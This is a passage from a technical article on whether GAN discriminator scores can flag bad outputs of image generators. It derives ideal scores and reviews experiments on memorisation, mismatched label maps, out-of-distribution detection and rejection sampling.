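Although p(x) drops out of the ideal score, it still affects training, because the objective weights each input by its frequency. A discriminator that gives 0.5 to every output for some input loses at most log 4, or about 1.39, on that input compared with a perfect one. This lowers the whole objective by up to 0.139 for the common input, but only by up to 0.0000014 for the rare one. Training therefore strongly corrects the discriminator's scores for the common input but barely corrects them for the rare one.

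The cancellation does not depend on the particular loss. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) gives the ideal output for a whole family of losses, and it is always a function of the ratio between the two probabilities. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018) uses another common loss, the hinge loss, with which the discriminator can output any number instead of a probability. For a given pair, the ideal output is 1 if the pair is more probable as a real one, −1 if it is more probable as a generated one, and any value between −1 and 1 if the two are equally probable. This ideal output doesn't depend on p(x) either, and it is −1 both for an image that the generator produces slightly too often and for a terrible one.

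The cancellation depends on how developers choose the inputs. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conditions a discriminator on a diffusion model's noise level. The researchers draw noise levels uniformly for both real and generated samples, so the level cancels. If a developer instead took the generated pairs from users' requests and the real pairs from the training set, the inputs would not cancel. For an input ten times as common in the requests as in the training set, even a perfect output would have an ideal score of 1/11, or about 0.09. The score would then contain information about which inputs are unusual, but it would also penalise good outputs for those inputs.

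Miyato and Koyama also show that the score combines two separate comparisons. In the notation used here,

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{q(x\mid y)}+\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The first term on the right compares how well the input fits the image in real and generated pairs. The second leaves out the input and compares how common the image is in each set. A good result on one can offset a poor result on the other. For example, suppose a kind of image is four times as common in the real data as in the output, so its second ratio is 4. If it is paired with an input that suits it badly, giving a first ratio of 1/4, the pair scores 0.5, the same as a perfect output.

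### Scores for the grey crop

The earlier crop of grey texture could have come from a wall, a sky or an elephant, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, we treat each as a single picture. The table gives the ideal scores for three generators.

| Generator | Draws wall / sky / elephant | Score of wall | Score of sky | Score of elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
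| Always a wall | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Too many elephants | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the photograph showed an elephant, a wall is the wrong output, but the perfect sampler's wall and elephant both score 0.5. The third generator draws elephants twice as often as it should, so its wall scores higher than its elephant.

None of these scores would change if the photograph had shown a wall, because the discriminator receives only the crop and the output.

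### Inputs that training never included

If the training distribution contains no yaks, then p(x) = 0 for a photograph of a yak. The real and generated pairs then both have zero probability, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the ideal score is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined outside the real and generated data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* avoids the problem by assuming that both probabilities are above zero everywhere, because otherwise some points would never appear in training.

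If a generator turns a familiar input, such as an ordinary photograph of a van, into a hedge, p(y|x) is zero but q(y|x) is not, so the ideal score is 0. If it turns an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a yak, into a hedge, there is no correct score for the discriminator to approximate.

The discriminator still outputs a score for the yak, but its parameters were fitted to other pairs, so the score is a by-product of that training. The hedge has the leaves, edges and lighting of hedges in the training data, so a high score would be unsurprising. A low score is also possible, perhaps because the discriminator responds to the strange input. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) reports the common criticism that discriminators used to find unusual data learn to recognise what the generator produces, not arbitrary anomalies.

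The boundary is less clear in real datasets because hardly any photograph occurs twice, so almost every new input is literally missing from the training set. A discriminator can still give a useful score to a new street scene if it generalises from similar ones, but the formula for the ideal score doesn't specify how far it should generalise.

*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that actual training compares a finite list of real images with a continuous range of generated ones. The formula, taken literally, then gives a score of 1 to each training image and 0 to everything else the generator can produce. A discriminator that memorised its training set would come close to this and would give low scores even to excellent new images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would lead to overfitting, and they updated it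 only once per generator update.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network can become more certain on strange inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large class of classifiers when the inputs can grow without limit.

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a simple linear formula in each. If someone multiplies an input u by an ever larger number α, the result eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the last number that a discriminator computes before converting it to a probability has the form αv·u + c, where v and c are fixed. The score is

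$$D(\alpha u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha v\cdot u+c)}}.$$

As α grows, the score approaches 1 if v·u is positive and 0 if it is negative. For example, with v·u = 0.5 and c = 0, the score is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. The theorem does not determine the sign, so the discriminator can score a strange input as almost certainly real or almost certainly generated.

Hein and colleagues proved this for classifiers with any number of classes, and a discriminator that outputs a probability is the two-class case. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units (leaky units shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero), and the usual kinds of pooling. It does not cover attention layers, which multiply features by one another, so it leaves out many discriminators built from diffusion models. A discriminator trained with the hinge loss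 does not convert its score to a probability, and the raw score of a network the theorem covers would rise or fall without limit.

The pix2pix discriminator is a borderline case for the theorem. It consists of convolutions and leaky ReLU units and ends in a probability, but it also contains batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and spread. The theorem applies if the mean and spread stay fixed after training. If the program recalculates them for each test image, the rescaling removes most of the effect of α. Even with fixed values, the theorem applies to each patch separately. Some patches' scores may approach 1 and others 0, so the average can end up anywhere in between.

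Images also have a limited range of pixel values, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to them. They tested the behaviour in experiments instead. One network learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the network's average confidence in its top category, which cannot be lower than 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With added noise images |
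|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, except on the adjusted noise. But it was still too high to flag unfamiliar images reliably. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also accept 78% of the house numbers and 67% of the classrooms. The extreme confidence described by the theorem appeared when the researchers multiplied noise images by large numbers and then clipped them to valid pixel values. The network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

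For the last column, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them and on similar images. This worked well for noise and for pictures of house numbers, but it didn't help with pictures of classrooms, which look more like the training photographs. Unusual inputs to an image generator are mostly real photographs too, so they may resemble the classrooms more than the noise.

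Hein and colleagues also proved that another kind of network, whose units respond only near particular training examples, gives about the same probability to every class when the input is far from all those examples. In a classifier with ten classes, near-equal probabilities clearly indicate uncertainty. A discriminator has only two classes, so it would output about 0.5, which is also the ideal score for a perfect generator's images. Even a discriminator of this kind would therefore give about the same score to an image far from its training examples and to an image with nothing wrong.

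### A good generator makes the score less useful

As the generator improves, q approaches p and the ideal score approaches 0.5 for every image. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how this affects a discriminator used to detect anomalies. Early in training, the generator's outputs are nearly random, and the discriminator learns to separate them from real data. As the outputs get closer to the real data, the discriminator learns a tighter boundary around it. Once the two distributions match, the score from a discriminator with enough capacity converges to 0.5, and the discriminator gets worse at detecting anomalies.

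The generator is also trained to raise the same score that is supposed to reveal its mistakes. If an error scores low, training adjusts the generator to avoid it. The errors that remain are mostly those that the discriminator scores well, those on inputs too rare to influence training much, and those that the generator lacks the capacity to fix. The omission of people from generated churches may be an error of the last kind, which could still score low after training.

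In practice, scores need not settle at 0.5. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that developers rarely train the discriminator to its optimum. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) gives another reason. Real photographs and generated images each fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. If these two parts hardly overlap, a perfect discriminator exists that gives 1 to almost every real image and 0 to almost every generated one. Such a discriminator can't rank the generator's outputs, because a flawless street and a street with half a dog would both score 0.

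### Small windows

A PatchGAN's score is an average over small patches, which limits the errors it can penalise. Isola and colleagues describe their PatchGAN as a kind of texture or style loss. It treats pixels more than a patch apart as independent, and they relied on the L1 term for the overall layout. They tried four patch sizes on street photographs 256 pixels wide, always with the L1 term, and counted correct pixels with the same recognition network as before.

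| Patch size | Correct pixels | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 39% | more varied colours, no gain in sharpness |
| 16 × 16 | 65% | sharp, with repeated tile patterns |
| 70 × 70 | 66% | sharp, with fewer tile patterns |
| 286 × 286 | 42% | similar in appearance to 70 × 70 |

A discriminator that judges single pixels can't penalise blur, since one pixel is neither sharp nor blurred. With 16-pixel patches, it can penalise blur but not the repetition between tiles, which doesn't fit within a patch. By the same logic, a 70-pixel patch can contain a realistic piece of a leg without showing how many legs the animal has. Using the whole image did not help here. Isola and colleagues suggest that the largest discriminator may be harder to train because it has more layers and many more parameters.

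Averaging also dilutes local errors. Suppose 90 of an image's 900 overlapping patches cover a badly distorted dog and score 0.1, while the rest score 0.5. The average is still 0.46. A developer could look at the lowest patch scores instead, but they would not reveal a mistake larger than a patch.

Outpainting makes this limit worse. A conditional patch discriminator receives the matching window of the input along with each patch of the output. That window is blank far from the known part of the picture. If the known part contains an elephant's ear and the generator draws a concrete wall a few hundred pixels away, no patch contains both, and each patch looks realistic on its own.

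A larger window can cause a different problem when the real images lack something that the inputs contain. In *On the Role of Receptive Field in Unsupervised Sim-to-Real Image Translation*, Jaipuria, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a system called UNIT to make computer-generated pictures of trailers look like photographs. All 9,000 simulated trailers had A-shaped couplers, and all 9,349 real ones had straight couplers. The two sets were unpaired, so the discriminator received only an image and classified it as real or generated.

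The cancellation does not apply in this set-up, because the real and generated images come from different scenes. No real image shows an A-shaped coupler, so p(y) is zero for a faithful translation, and an ideal discriminator gives it a score of 0. A trailer with the wrong, straight coupler can score higher. With windows of 46 by 46 pixels, the generator replaced the A-shaped couplers with straight ones and changed the number of vertical bars on the trailer and the position of the sun. In a second test, simulated car parks turned into highways, because all the real photographs came from cars on highways.

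When Jaipuria and colleagues reduced the windows to 16 by 16 pixels, the trailers kept their couplers. A window of that size never contains a whole coupler, so the discriminator cannot penalise its shape. A discriminator with large windows can thus penalise a correct but unfamiliar object, while one with small windows may penalise neither the correct object nor its substitute. The trailer images also looked less realistic with the smallest windows.

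The measurements support this less clearly than the pictures do. The researchers measured changes in content by comparing the edges in the input and output for 500 trailer images, where a lower score means a closer match. The original system scored 11.03. Two versions with 22-pixel windows scored 10.35 and 11.21, and two with 10-pixel windows scored 9.51 and 11.06. A version with 40-pixel windows scored 12.20, worse than the original, whose windows were larger still. The original also used a loss term that the modified versions lacked, so window size was not the only difference.

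### Real pixels in the scored image

In outpainting, part of the image that the discriminator scores may not come from the generator. Karimi Dastjerdi and colleagues copy the known pixels of the photograph over ImmerseGAN's output before passing it to the discriminator. This lets the discriminator compare the known and generated parts and penalise a visible border between them.

Copying the known pixels would not distort an ideal discriminator's score. They are the same in the real and generated versions, so they cancel as p(x) does, and only the new part affects the score. With a trained discriminator, they may not cancel. If the photograph shows a yak, the unfamiliar fur is now part of the scored image and could raise or lower the score regardless of how good the surroundings are.

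Copying the known pixels into the output also hides errors when the discriminator averages its scores over patches. Suppose half of the picture is known and its patches score 0.5, the ideal value for pixels that are identical in the real and generated images. If the generated half is poor and scores 0.1, the average is 0.3. If three quarters of the picture is known, the average rises to 0.4, even though the generated part is just as poor. Scores for wide and narrow photographs are therefore not comparable unless the developer counts only the patches in the generated part.

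### When the score does carry information

The score is most useful when the generator is poor and training data is ample. Suppose the generator often returns a blurred street for the input that makes up a tenth of the data. If that image has a probability of 0.02 under the generator but only 0.0001 in the real data, its ideal score is 0.0001/0.0201, or about 0.005. With 100,000 real examples of the input, a discriminator has ample training data.

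Goodfellow and colleagues report that early in ordinary GAN training, the discriminator can reject the generator's outputs with high confidence because they clearly differ from the training data. The scores can be so close to zero that log(1 − D) hardly changes, which leaves the generator little to learn from. They therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D instead, which gives a much stronger signal when scores are low.

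A conditional discriminator can also learn to detect mismatches between familiar inputs and outputs. The street scenes generated by pix2pix matched their label maps far better when the discriminator also received the maps, even without the L1 term, so its scores must have depended partly on how well the two matched.

The ideal score can be informative even for a rare input. Suppose yaks appear in one in 1,000 training pairs, and for one yak photograph the generator draws a hedge with probability 0.9. If the real probability of that hedge is 0.001, its ideal score is about 0.001, so an ideal discriminator would detect the substitution. A million training pairs would include about 1,000 with yaks, which may be enough for a trained discriminator to learn to detect it too.

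If yaks appear in only one in a million pairs, the ideal score is the same, but the training set contains about one yak. The generator can supply unlimited wrong outputs for that photograph, and the discriminator may learn to reject them. Or it may learn only to recognise that photograph, and then give a high score when the generator produces a hedge instead of the next yak.

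## Tests of discriminators as failure detectors

A trained discriminator only approximates the ideal score, and no ideal score exists for inputs that the training data lacked, so only experiments can show how it scores a mismatched pair, a new photograph or an unfamiliar object.

### Photographs with the wrong label map

A conditional discriminator receives the input along with the image, but nothing forces its score to depend on the input. Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021), in *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?*, tested whether it does. They trained pix2pix to turn label maps into street photographs, using 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Then they paired each of 500 real validation photographs with the label map of a different photograph. A discriminator that compares the photograph with the map should score these pairs as fake.

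To rule out undertraining as the cause, they froze the generator and trained the discriminator alone for one more pass through the data. It still scored the mismatched photographs as real 99.9% of the time. In their plots, real photographs received about the same range of scores with the wrong map as with the right one. The discriminator also accepted real photographs paired with maps that marked every pixel as road, every pixel as car, or no object anywhere.

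This is consistent with the formula for the ideal score. Neither the real nor the generated training pairs combine a photograph with another street's map, so the formula gives 0/0, as it does for the yak. The discriminator had learned to tell real photographs from generated ones, and the photographs in these mismatched pairs were real.

Boulahbal and colleagues point out that the same label map usually appears in training with both a real and a generated image, so the map alone doesn't help to tell them apart. They tried separating the real and generated images within each batch and feeding the map into the network in several ways, but neither changed the result. They conclude that the standard conditional GAN cannot learn to compare an image with its label map.

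That conclusion is probably too broad. When Isola and colleagues trained pix2pix without the L1 term, the outputs matched their label maps far better if the discriminator also received the maps, so it must have used them. With the L1 term, the maps made little difference. Boulahbal and colleagues kept the L1 term, which already pulls each output towards the correct layout. The discriminator therefore rarely receives a badly mismatched fake, and learning to penalise one would barely reduce its loss. If this is the reason, the weakness should affect many systems, since developers commonly add such terms. The L1 term also works only during training, so it can't correct the output when a user supplies an unfamiliar input.

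### Adding wrong pairs to the training data

The remedy that Boulahbal and colleagues propose is to train the discriminator on wrong pairs as well. With $\tilde{x}$ for a label map from a different image, they add two terms to the discriminator's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1-D(\tilde{x},y))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1-D(\tilde{x},\hat{y}))\bigr].$$

The first term lowers the score of real photographs paired with the wrong map, and the second does the same for generated images. Shuffling the existing data supplies all the wrong pairs, so the method needs no new images. The retrained discriminator rejected the mismatched real photographs 91.9% of the time. A perfect result may be impossible on this test, because most street scenes have road at the bottom. A 70-pixel patch of road fits any map that marks road in the same place, even if the map belongs to another photograph.

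The generators improved too. The table gives FID, where lower is better, and mIoU, where higher is better. mIoU measures how well the regions a separate recognition network finds in the output overlap those in the label map. pix2pixHD, SPADE and CC-FPSE are later label-to-image GANs.

| Model | FID, standard | FID, with wrong pairs | mIoU, standard | mIoU, with wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
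| pix2pixHD | 66.7 | 60.1 | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| SPADE | 65.5 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| CC-FPSE | 52.4 | 53.5 | 61.8 | 63.9 |

For the original pix2pix, the main benefit was that it learned faster. After 163,000 training steps, its mIoU was 24.5 with the wrong pairs and 14.7 without them, but after 595,000 steps the figures were 28.3 and 26.4. Real photographs scored 29.6 on this version of the test. The method also helped a GAN that makes small pictures from a category name. A classifier assigned 92.0% of its pictures to the requested category, up from 86.5%.

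Reed, Akata and colleagues used a similar idea five years earlier in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016). Their GAN drew birds and flowers from captions, such as one describing a small bird with a pink breast. They argued that an ordinary conditional discriminator has to learn without explicit guidance that a fake can either look unrealistic or look realistic but not fit the caption. Early in training, it can reject fakes without using the caption because the images look so bad. They therefore added real images with mismatched captions, which the discriminator had to score as fake.

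Their results give little evidence of how well this worked as a check, because they compared generated images by eye and did not test the discriminator separately. On birds, both the ordinary GAN and the version with mismatched captions got some colours right, but the images didn't look real. The birds looked plausible only when they made a different change and trained the generator on blends of two captions. On flowers, even the ordinary GAN produced plausible images that matched the text.

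Training on wrong pairs also changes the meaning of the score. With the terms that Boulahbal and colleagues add, the ideal score becomes

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+q(y\mid x)+p(y)+q(y)},$$

where p(y) and q(y) are how common the image is among all real and all generated images. A photograph with another street's map now has an ideal score of 0, because p(y|x) is zero and p(y) is not. Now take a perfect generator, so that q equals p. If the label map is detailed, the right photograph is far more probable given the map than it is overall, and the score is close to 0.5. The grey crop fits a wall, a sky and an elephant equally well, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. Each of the three then scores 0.25, whichever one is correct.

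The new score would therefore tend to be lower for low-content inputs, even when the output is as good as possible. That could help flag ambiguous inputs, but it could not show that the wall should have been an elephant. Boulahbal and colleagues did not test this. Their wrong pairs were also easier to detect than many real failures. A map from another street is wrong in many places, whereas a generator that replaces a yak with a hedge may still get the road, the houses and the sky right.

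### New photographs that score like fakes

A useful detector must accept good images that were not in its training data, since a good output is itself a new image. The pix2pix discriminator passed a version of this test when it accepted nearly all the validation photographs, even when they were paired with the wrong maps. Larger discriminators that score whole images can reject good images that they were not trained on.

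*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates images from category names. Its discriminator has up to 88 million parameters in the version for images 128 pixels wide. Brock and colleagues took discriminators from before training collapsed and tested them on real photographs from ImageNet. The discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs but only 50% to 55% of the validation photographs, because they had largely memorised the training set. A developer who used such a discriminator to filter outputs could expect it to reject about half of all good images.

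Regularisation, which restricts a network during training, did not stop the discriminator memorising its training images. Brock and colleagues suggested that memorisation might call for a smaller discriminator or dropout, but both made training worse. They don't regard memorisation as a defect, because the discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful training signal, not to generalise. The generator did not seem to copy training images, since those closest to its outputs looked clearly different. A GAN can therefore produce good new images while its discriminator is nearly useless for judging new photographs.

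In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for realistic images, on subsets of different sizes from a collection of 70,000 faces and tracked the discriminator's scores. The scores for real and generated faces overlapped at first but drifted apart during training, and FID began to rise at about the point where too little overlap remained. Both happened earlier with fewer training images. Meanwhile, the scores of held-out real faces moved towards those of the generated ones.

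They put this drift into a single number, using raw scores before conversion to a probability. With t, h and g for the average scores of training, held-out and generated images, it is

$$r_v=\frac{t-h}{t-g}.$$

Suppose the average score is 3 for training images, −2 for held-out images and −3 for generated images. Then $r_v$ is 5/6. A value of 0 means that held-out images score the same as training images on average, and 1 means that they score the same as generated images. Computing $r_v$ takes only a few hundred held-out images, so anyone who plans to use a discriminator as a detector could do this first.

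To limit the overfitting, Karras and colleagues randomly flip, rotate, shift and recolour every real and generated image before the discriminator receives it. The program makes these changes more likely when the discriminator's confidence on its training images rises above a target, and less likely when it falls below. Confidence here is the share of training images with a positive raw score minus the share with a negative one. The target is 0.6, which corresponds to 80% positive and 20% negative. This measure needs no held-out images, which helps when data is scarce.

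With this method, the scores of real and generated faces kept overlapping, and a few thousand images could give good results. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, reports that overfitting no longer occurred even on small datasets. In the original experiments, however, the program eventually applied the changes almost all the time when it had only 2,000 faces, and FID began to worsen once the probability of applying them passed about 0.5. With 140,000 images (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), every kind of change did harm.

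Karras and colleagues measured the generator's quality, not whether the discriminator could pick out individual bad outputs. But they also observed that without the random changes, the discriminator came to depend on only a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that otherwise made no sense. Such images could presumably still get high scores.

### Ones and nines that pass for fours

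A discriminator should give high scores to new photographs of a familiar subject and low scores to images of anything else. Smutny (2025) tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, with the aim of finding mislabelled or tampered images in data from the internet. Smutny trained ten GANs, each on 1,000 examples of a single digit, and kept the discriminators. Each discriminator then scored 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of the other nine.

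The discriminator for zeros scored zeros clearly higher than other digits, so a threshold could separate them. Most of the ten discriminators, such as the one for fives, separated their digit less clearly or failed on a few similar digits. The discriminator for fours scored ones and nines higher than fours, so a filter based on it would let the wrong digits through and might discard the right ones.

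Smutny attributes this to shared features, since ones, fours and nines have similar strokes. The training method probably contributes too. The generator for fours learned to draw fours, so the fakes used to train the discriminator were mostly bad fours, and nothing trained it to reject a clean nine. It may even have learned to give lower scores to details found in badly drawn fours but not in ones or nines.

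Smutny also perturbed digits of the correct class with increasing strength. With the threshold at the average score of clean images, the discriminators detected every altered image once the perturbation reached a strength of 0.2 to 0.3. However, this threshold also rejects roughly half of the clean images if their scores are spread evenly around the average. Smutny accepts false alarms because a person can review the flagged images. With the more usual threshold of zero, the discriminators detected few, if any, altered images below a strength of 0.1.

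Early versions output a probability, which was often 0.99 for most images whether the label was right or wrong, so Smutny used the raw score instead. The study presents its results mainly as plots and covers only simple networks, small grey images and unconditional GANs. It can show that a discriminator may score foreign content higher than real content, but not how often this happens with photographs.

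### Choosing a discriminator with real outliers

Discriminators can do much better if the developer has examples of what they should reject. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) studied how to recognise images that belong to none of the categories a classifier knows. Earlier researchers had found that GAN discriminators did this poorly. Kong and Ramanan argue that the main mistake was using the wrong version of the discriminator.

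Developers normally keep the network from the end of training, but a GAN's final discriminator may be a bad one. In theory, a perfect generator leaves the discriminator unable to separate anything, and in practice GAN training is unstable. Kong and Ramanan saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network, after each of about 50 passes through the data, and found that intermediate checkpoints often detected unfamiliar images best. A checkpoint's success at telling real images from generated ones did not predict its success with real unfamiliar images, so they could not use the training results to choose one. They instead kept the checkpoint that performed best on a validation set of real outliers.

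The method also trains the discriminator on features that a classification network extracts from images, instead of on pixels, and the generator produces fake features. One version adds real outliers to the training data as further examples for the discriminator to reject.

Their most demanding comparison of whole images used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, as the familiar data. The outliers came from four other datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits and street scenes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random outlier. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table covers the 12 cases in which the development and test outliers came from different datasets.

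| Detector | Receives | Use of real outliers | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-way classifier | pixels | training | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary two-way classifier | features | training | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| GAN discriminator | pixels | choosing the checkpoint | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| GAN discriminator | features | choosing the checkpoint | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GAN discriminator | features | training | 0.98 | 0.97 |

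The ordinary classifiers learned to reject the outliers they had trained on, but on pixels this did not carry over to new kinds of outlier. The GAN discriminators generalised much better, even when real outliers were used only to choose the checkpoint. The choice of outliers still mattered, since the pixel discriminator chosen with CIFAR-10 images scored 0.55 on handwritten digits and one chosen with house numbers scored 0.99.

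Another test is closer to the problem of the yak in the street. The detector had to find outlier pixels in ordinary street photographs. The 19 kinds of object that the Cityscapes benchmark evaluates counted as familiar, and anything else, such as a stroller, counted as an outlier. A discriminator trained on image patches reached an AUROC of only 0.55, even with the best checkpoint. Using features raised this to 0.71. Adding real outliers to the training data raised it to 0.76 with ten images and to about 0.89 with 2,900.

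The two tests probably gave different scores because one is harder than the other. A handwritten digit differs from a TinyImageNet photograph in colour, texture and composition. A stroller in a street scene has the same lighting and camera as everything around it, and so does a well-drawn substitute in a generated street. For detecting such substitutions, the score of 0.55 may be a better guide than the 0.94 in the table.

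Kong and Ramanan also warn that the scores are not calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a discriminator can do well on it even if nearly all its scores are above 0.5. A developer would need known examples to set a threshold. Kong and Ramanan add that an unrepresentative validation set could do serious damage, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of image that may occur. Their detectors identify unfamiliar images, not wrong outputs. A developer could use them to check a user's input for novelty before generation, but a familiar-looking hedge in the output would not count as an outlier.

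### Discarding bad samples

The best evidence in favour of discriminators comes from using them to choose among a generator's outputs. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, generate many images and keep each one with a probability that depends on its score. An ideal score D corresponds to a ratio of D/(1 − D) between how common the image is in the real data and how often the generator produces it. With M for the highest ratio among all images, the probability of keeping an image is

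$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}.$$

Suppose M is 8. An image with a score of 0.8 has a ratio of 4, so the program keeps it half of the time. An image with a score of 0.5 has a ratio of 1, so the program keeps it one time in eight. If the scores are ideal and the generator can produce everything in the real data, the images that remain follow the real distribution exactly.

Real discriminators fall short of this, so the method needs adjustments. Azadi and colleagues estimate M from 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, the unadjusted formula would have given 98.9% of the images less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance, so Azadi and colleagues shifted the probabilities to give about the top fifth of each batch at least an even chance.

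Azadi and colleagues tested SAGAN, which generates images from ImageNet category names. They added one layer to its trained discriminator and trained that layer to separate 10,000 real images from 10,000 generated ones. Using the discriminator to select images improved FID from 18.2 to 17.1 for the standard model and from 14.8 to 13.6 for a version with further training. The Inception Score, which rewards varied images that a classifier can confidently recognise, rose from 52 to 61 for the standard model and from 62 to 76 for the other. Out of 50,000 images, the 100 with the highest acceptance probabilities looked much better than the 100 with the lowest. A few images had a high probability even though the classifier could not place them in any category, which Azadi and colleagues attribute to the imperfect discriminator.

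A simpler experiment shows why they keep images at random instead of applying a cut-off. The real data consisted of points in 25 clusters. Their method raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% and lost no clusters. When the researchers instead discarded every point below a fixed score, while keeping the same number of points overall, they lost five clusters. With a discriminator that had not received extra training, the cut-off kept very good points from only four clusters and discarded valid points from the other 21. A failure detector normally uses such a cut-off, so it could also reject whole kinds of correct output.

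The success on ImageNet is compatible with the finding that BigGAN's discriminator memorised the same dataset, because selection only requires the discriminator to rank generated images against one another. A discriminator that scores new photographs much like fakes may still rank the fakes usefully. Azadi and colleagues also suspect that their regularised discriminator, though further from the ideal score, is less overfitted to the training images.

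The task is easier than detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs. Every category name was in the training data with many real photographs, and the generator supplied plenty of bad images for the same categories, so the discriminator could learn what goes wrong in images of a dog or a bus. Mistakes also matter less, because the program can discard most of its samples, including good ones, and still improve the averages that FID and the Inception Score measure. A user with one output for one photograph needs to know whether that image is wrong.

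Selection also can't supply an image the generator never makes. If ten samples for the yak photograph show nine hedges and a van, the discriminator can at best pick the most convincing of those ten. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several later methods that use a discriminator to improve a generator's samples, but notes that they take a lot of computation.

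### Close-ups

None of these studies measured discriminator scores on close-ups or tested the diffusion-based discriminators that now help train fast image generators. Only Smutny's experiment dates from 2025 or later, and its discriminators received only the image as input.

The nearest substitute is the label map with no objects. Like a featureless crop, it gives the discriminator almost nothing to compare with the image. The standard discriminator accepted real photographs paired with this map, but it also accepted photographs paired with detailed maps of the wrong street, so the result doesn't show that the lack of content mattered.

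A direct test could use crops of the same size, some showing only grey texture and others including the edge of an elephant's ear. Each crop would appear once with its true surroundings and once with realistic surroundings from a wall or a sky, blended in without a visible seam. For the bare texture, both versions should get similar scores, because either set of surroundings fits the crop. For the crop with the ear, the version with the wall or sky should score much lower. A discriminator that also gave both versions of the ear crop similar scores would be ignoring the input, as the one trained on Cityscapes did.

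## Other signals that an output should not be trusted

A discriminator detects failures best when it has trained on many similar ones, which is rarely true for the grey crop or the yak. Developers can compute several other signals, some from the input alone, before anything is generated, and others from one or more finished outputs. Most are better at detecting either close-ups or unfamiliar scenes.

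### Likelihood

Some generative models can calculate a probability, or likelihood, for any image. Autoregressive models multiply the probabilities of the pixels one after another. Normalizing flows, which turn an image into noise through reversible steps, calculate the likelihood directly. A simple test would be to train such a model on the generator's training inputs and reject any new input with a low likelihood.

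Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this test can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits, but photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Two other kinds of model behaved the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

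Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference partly by how much the images in each dataset vary. As a simplified example, suppose each training image consists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. The log-likelihood of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values, so training images average 1,536 below the constant. Images whose values have the same mean but a variance of ½ average only 768 below it, so their likelihood is typically higher. A uniform grey image, with 0 everywhere, has the highest likelihood, although the model would almost never generate it.

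In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found this pattern across many datasets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. The noise's likelihood rose steadily as the researchers averaged it over larger blocks.

They proposed a correction that subtracts the image's compressed size:

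$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression. A high S means that the model encodes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose the model uses 1 bit per dimension for a plain wall and the compressor uses 0.3, while for a familiar street they use 3.4 and 5. The wall has the higher likelihood, but its S is 0.7 and the street's is −1.6, so the correction marks the wall as the less familiar image.

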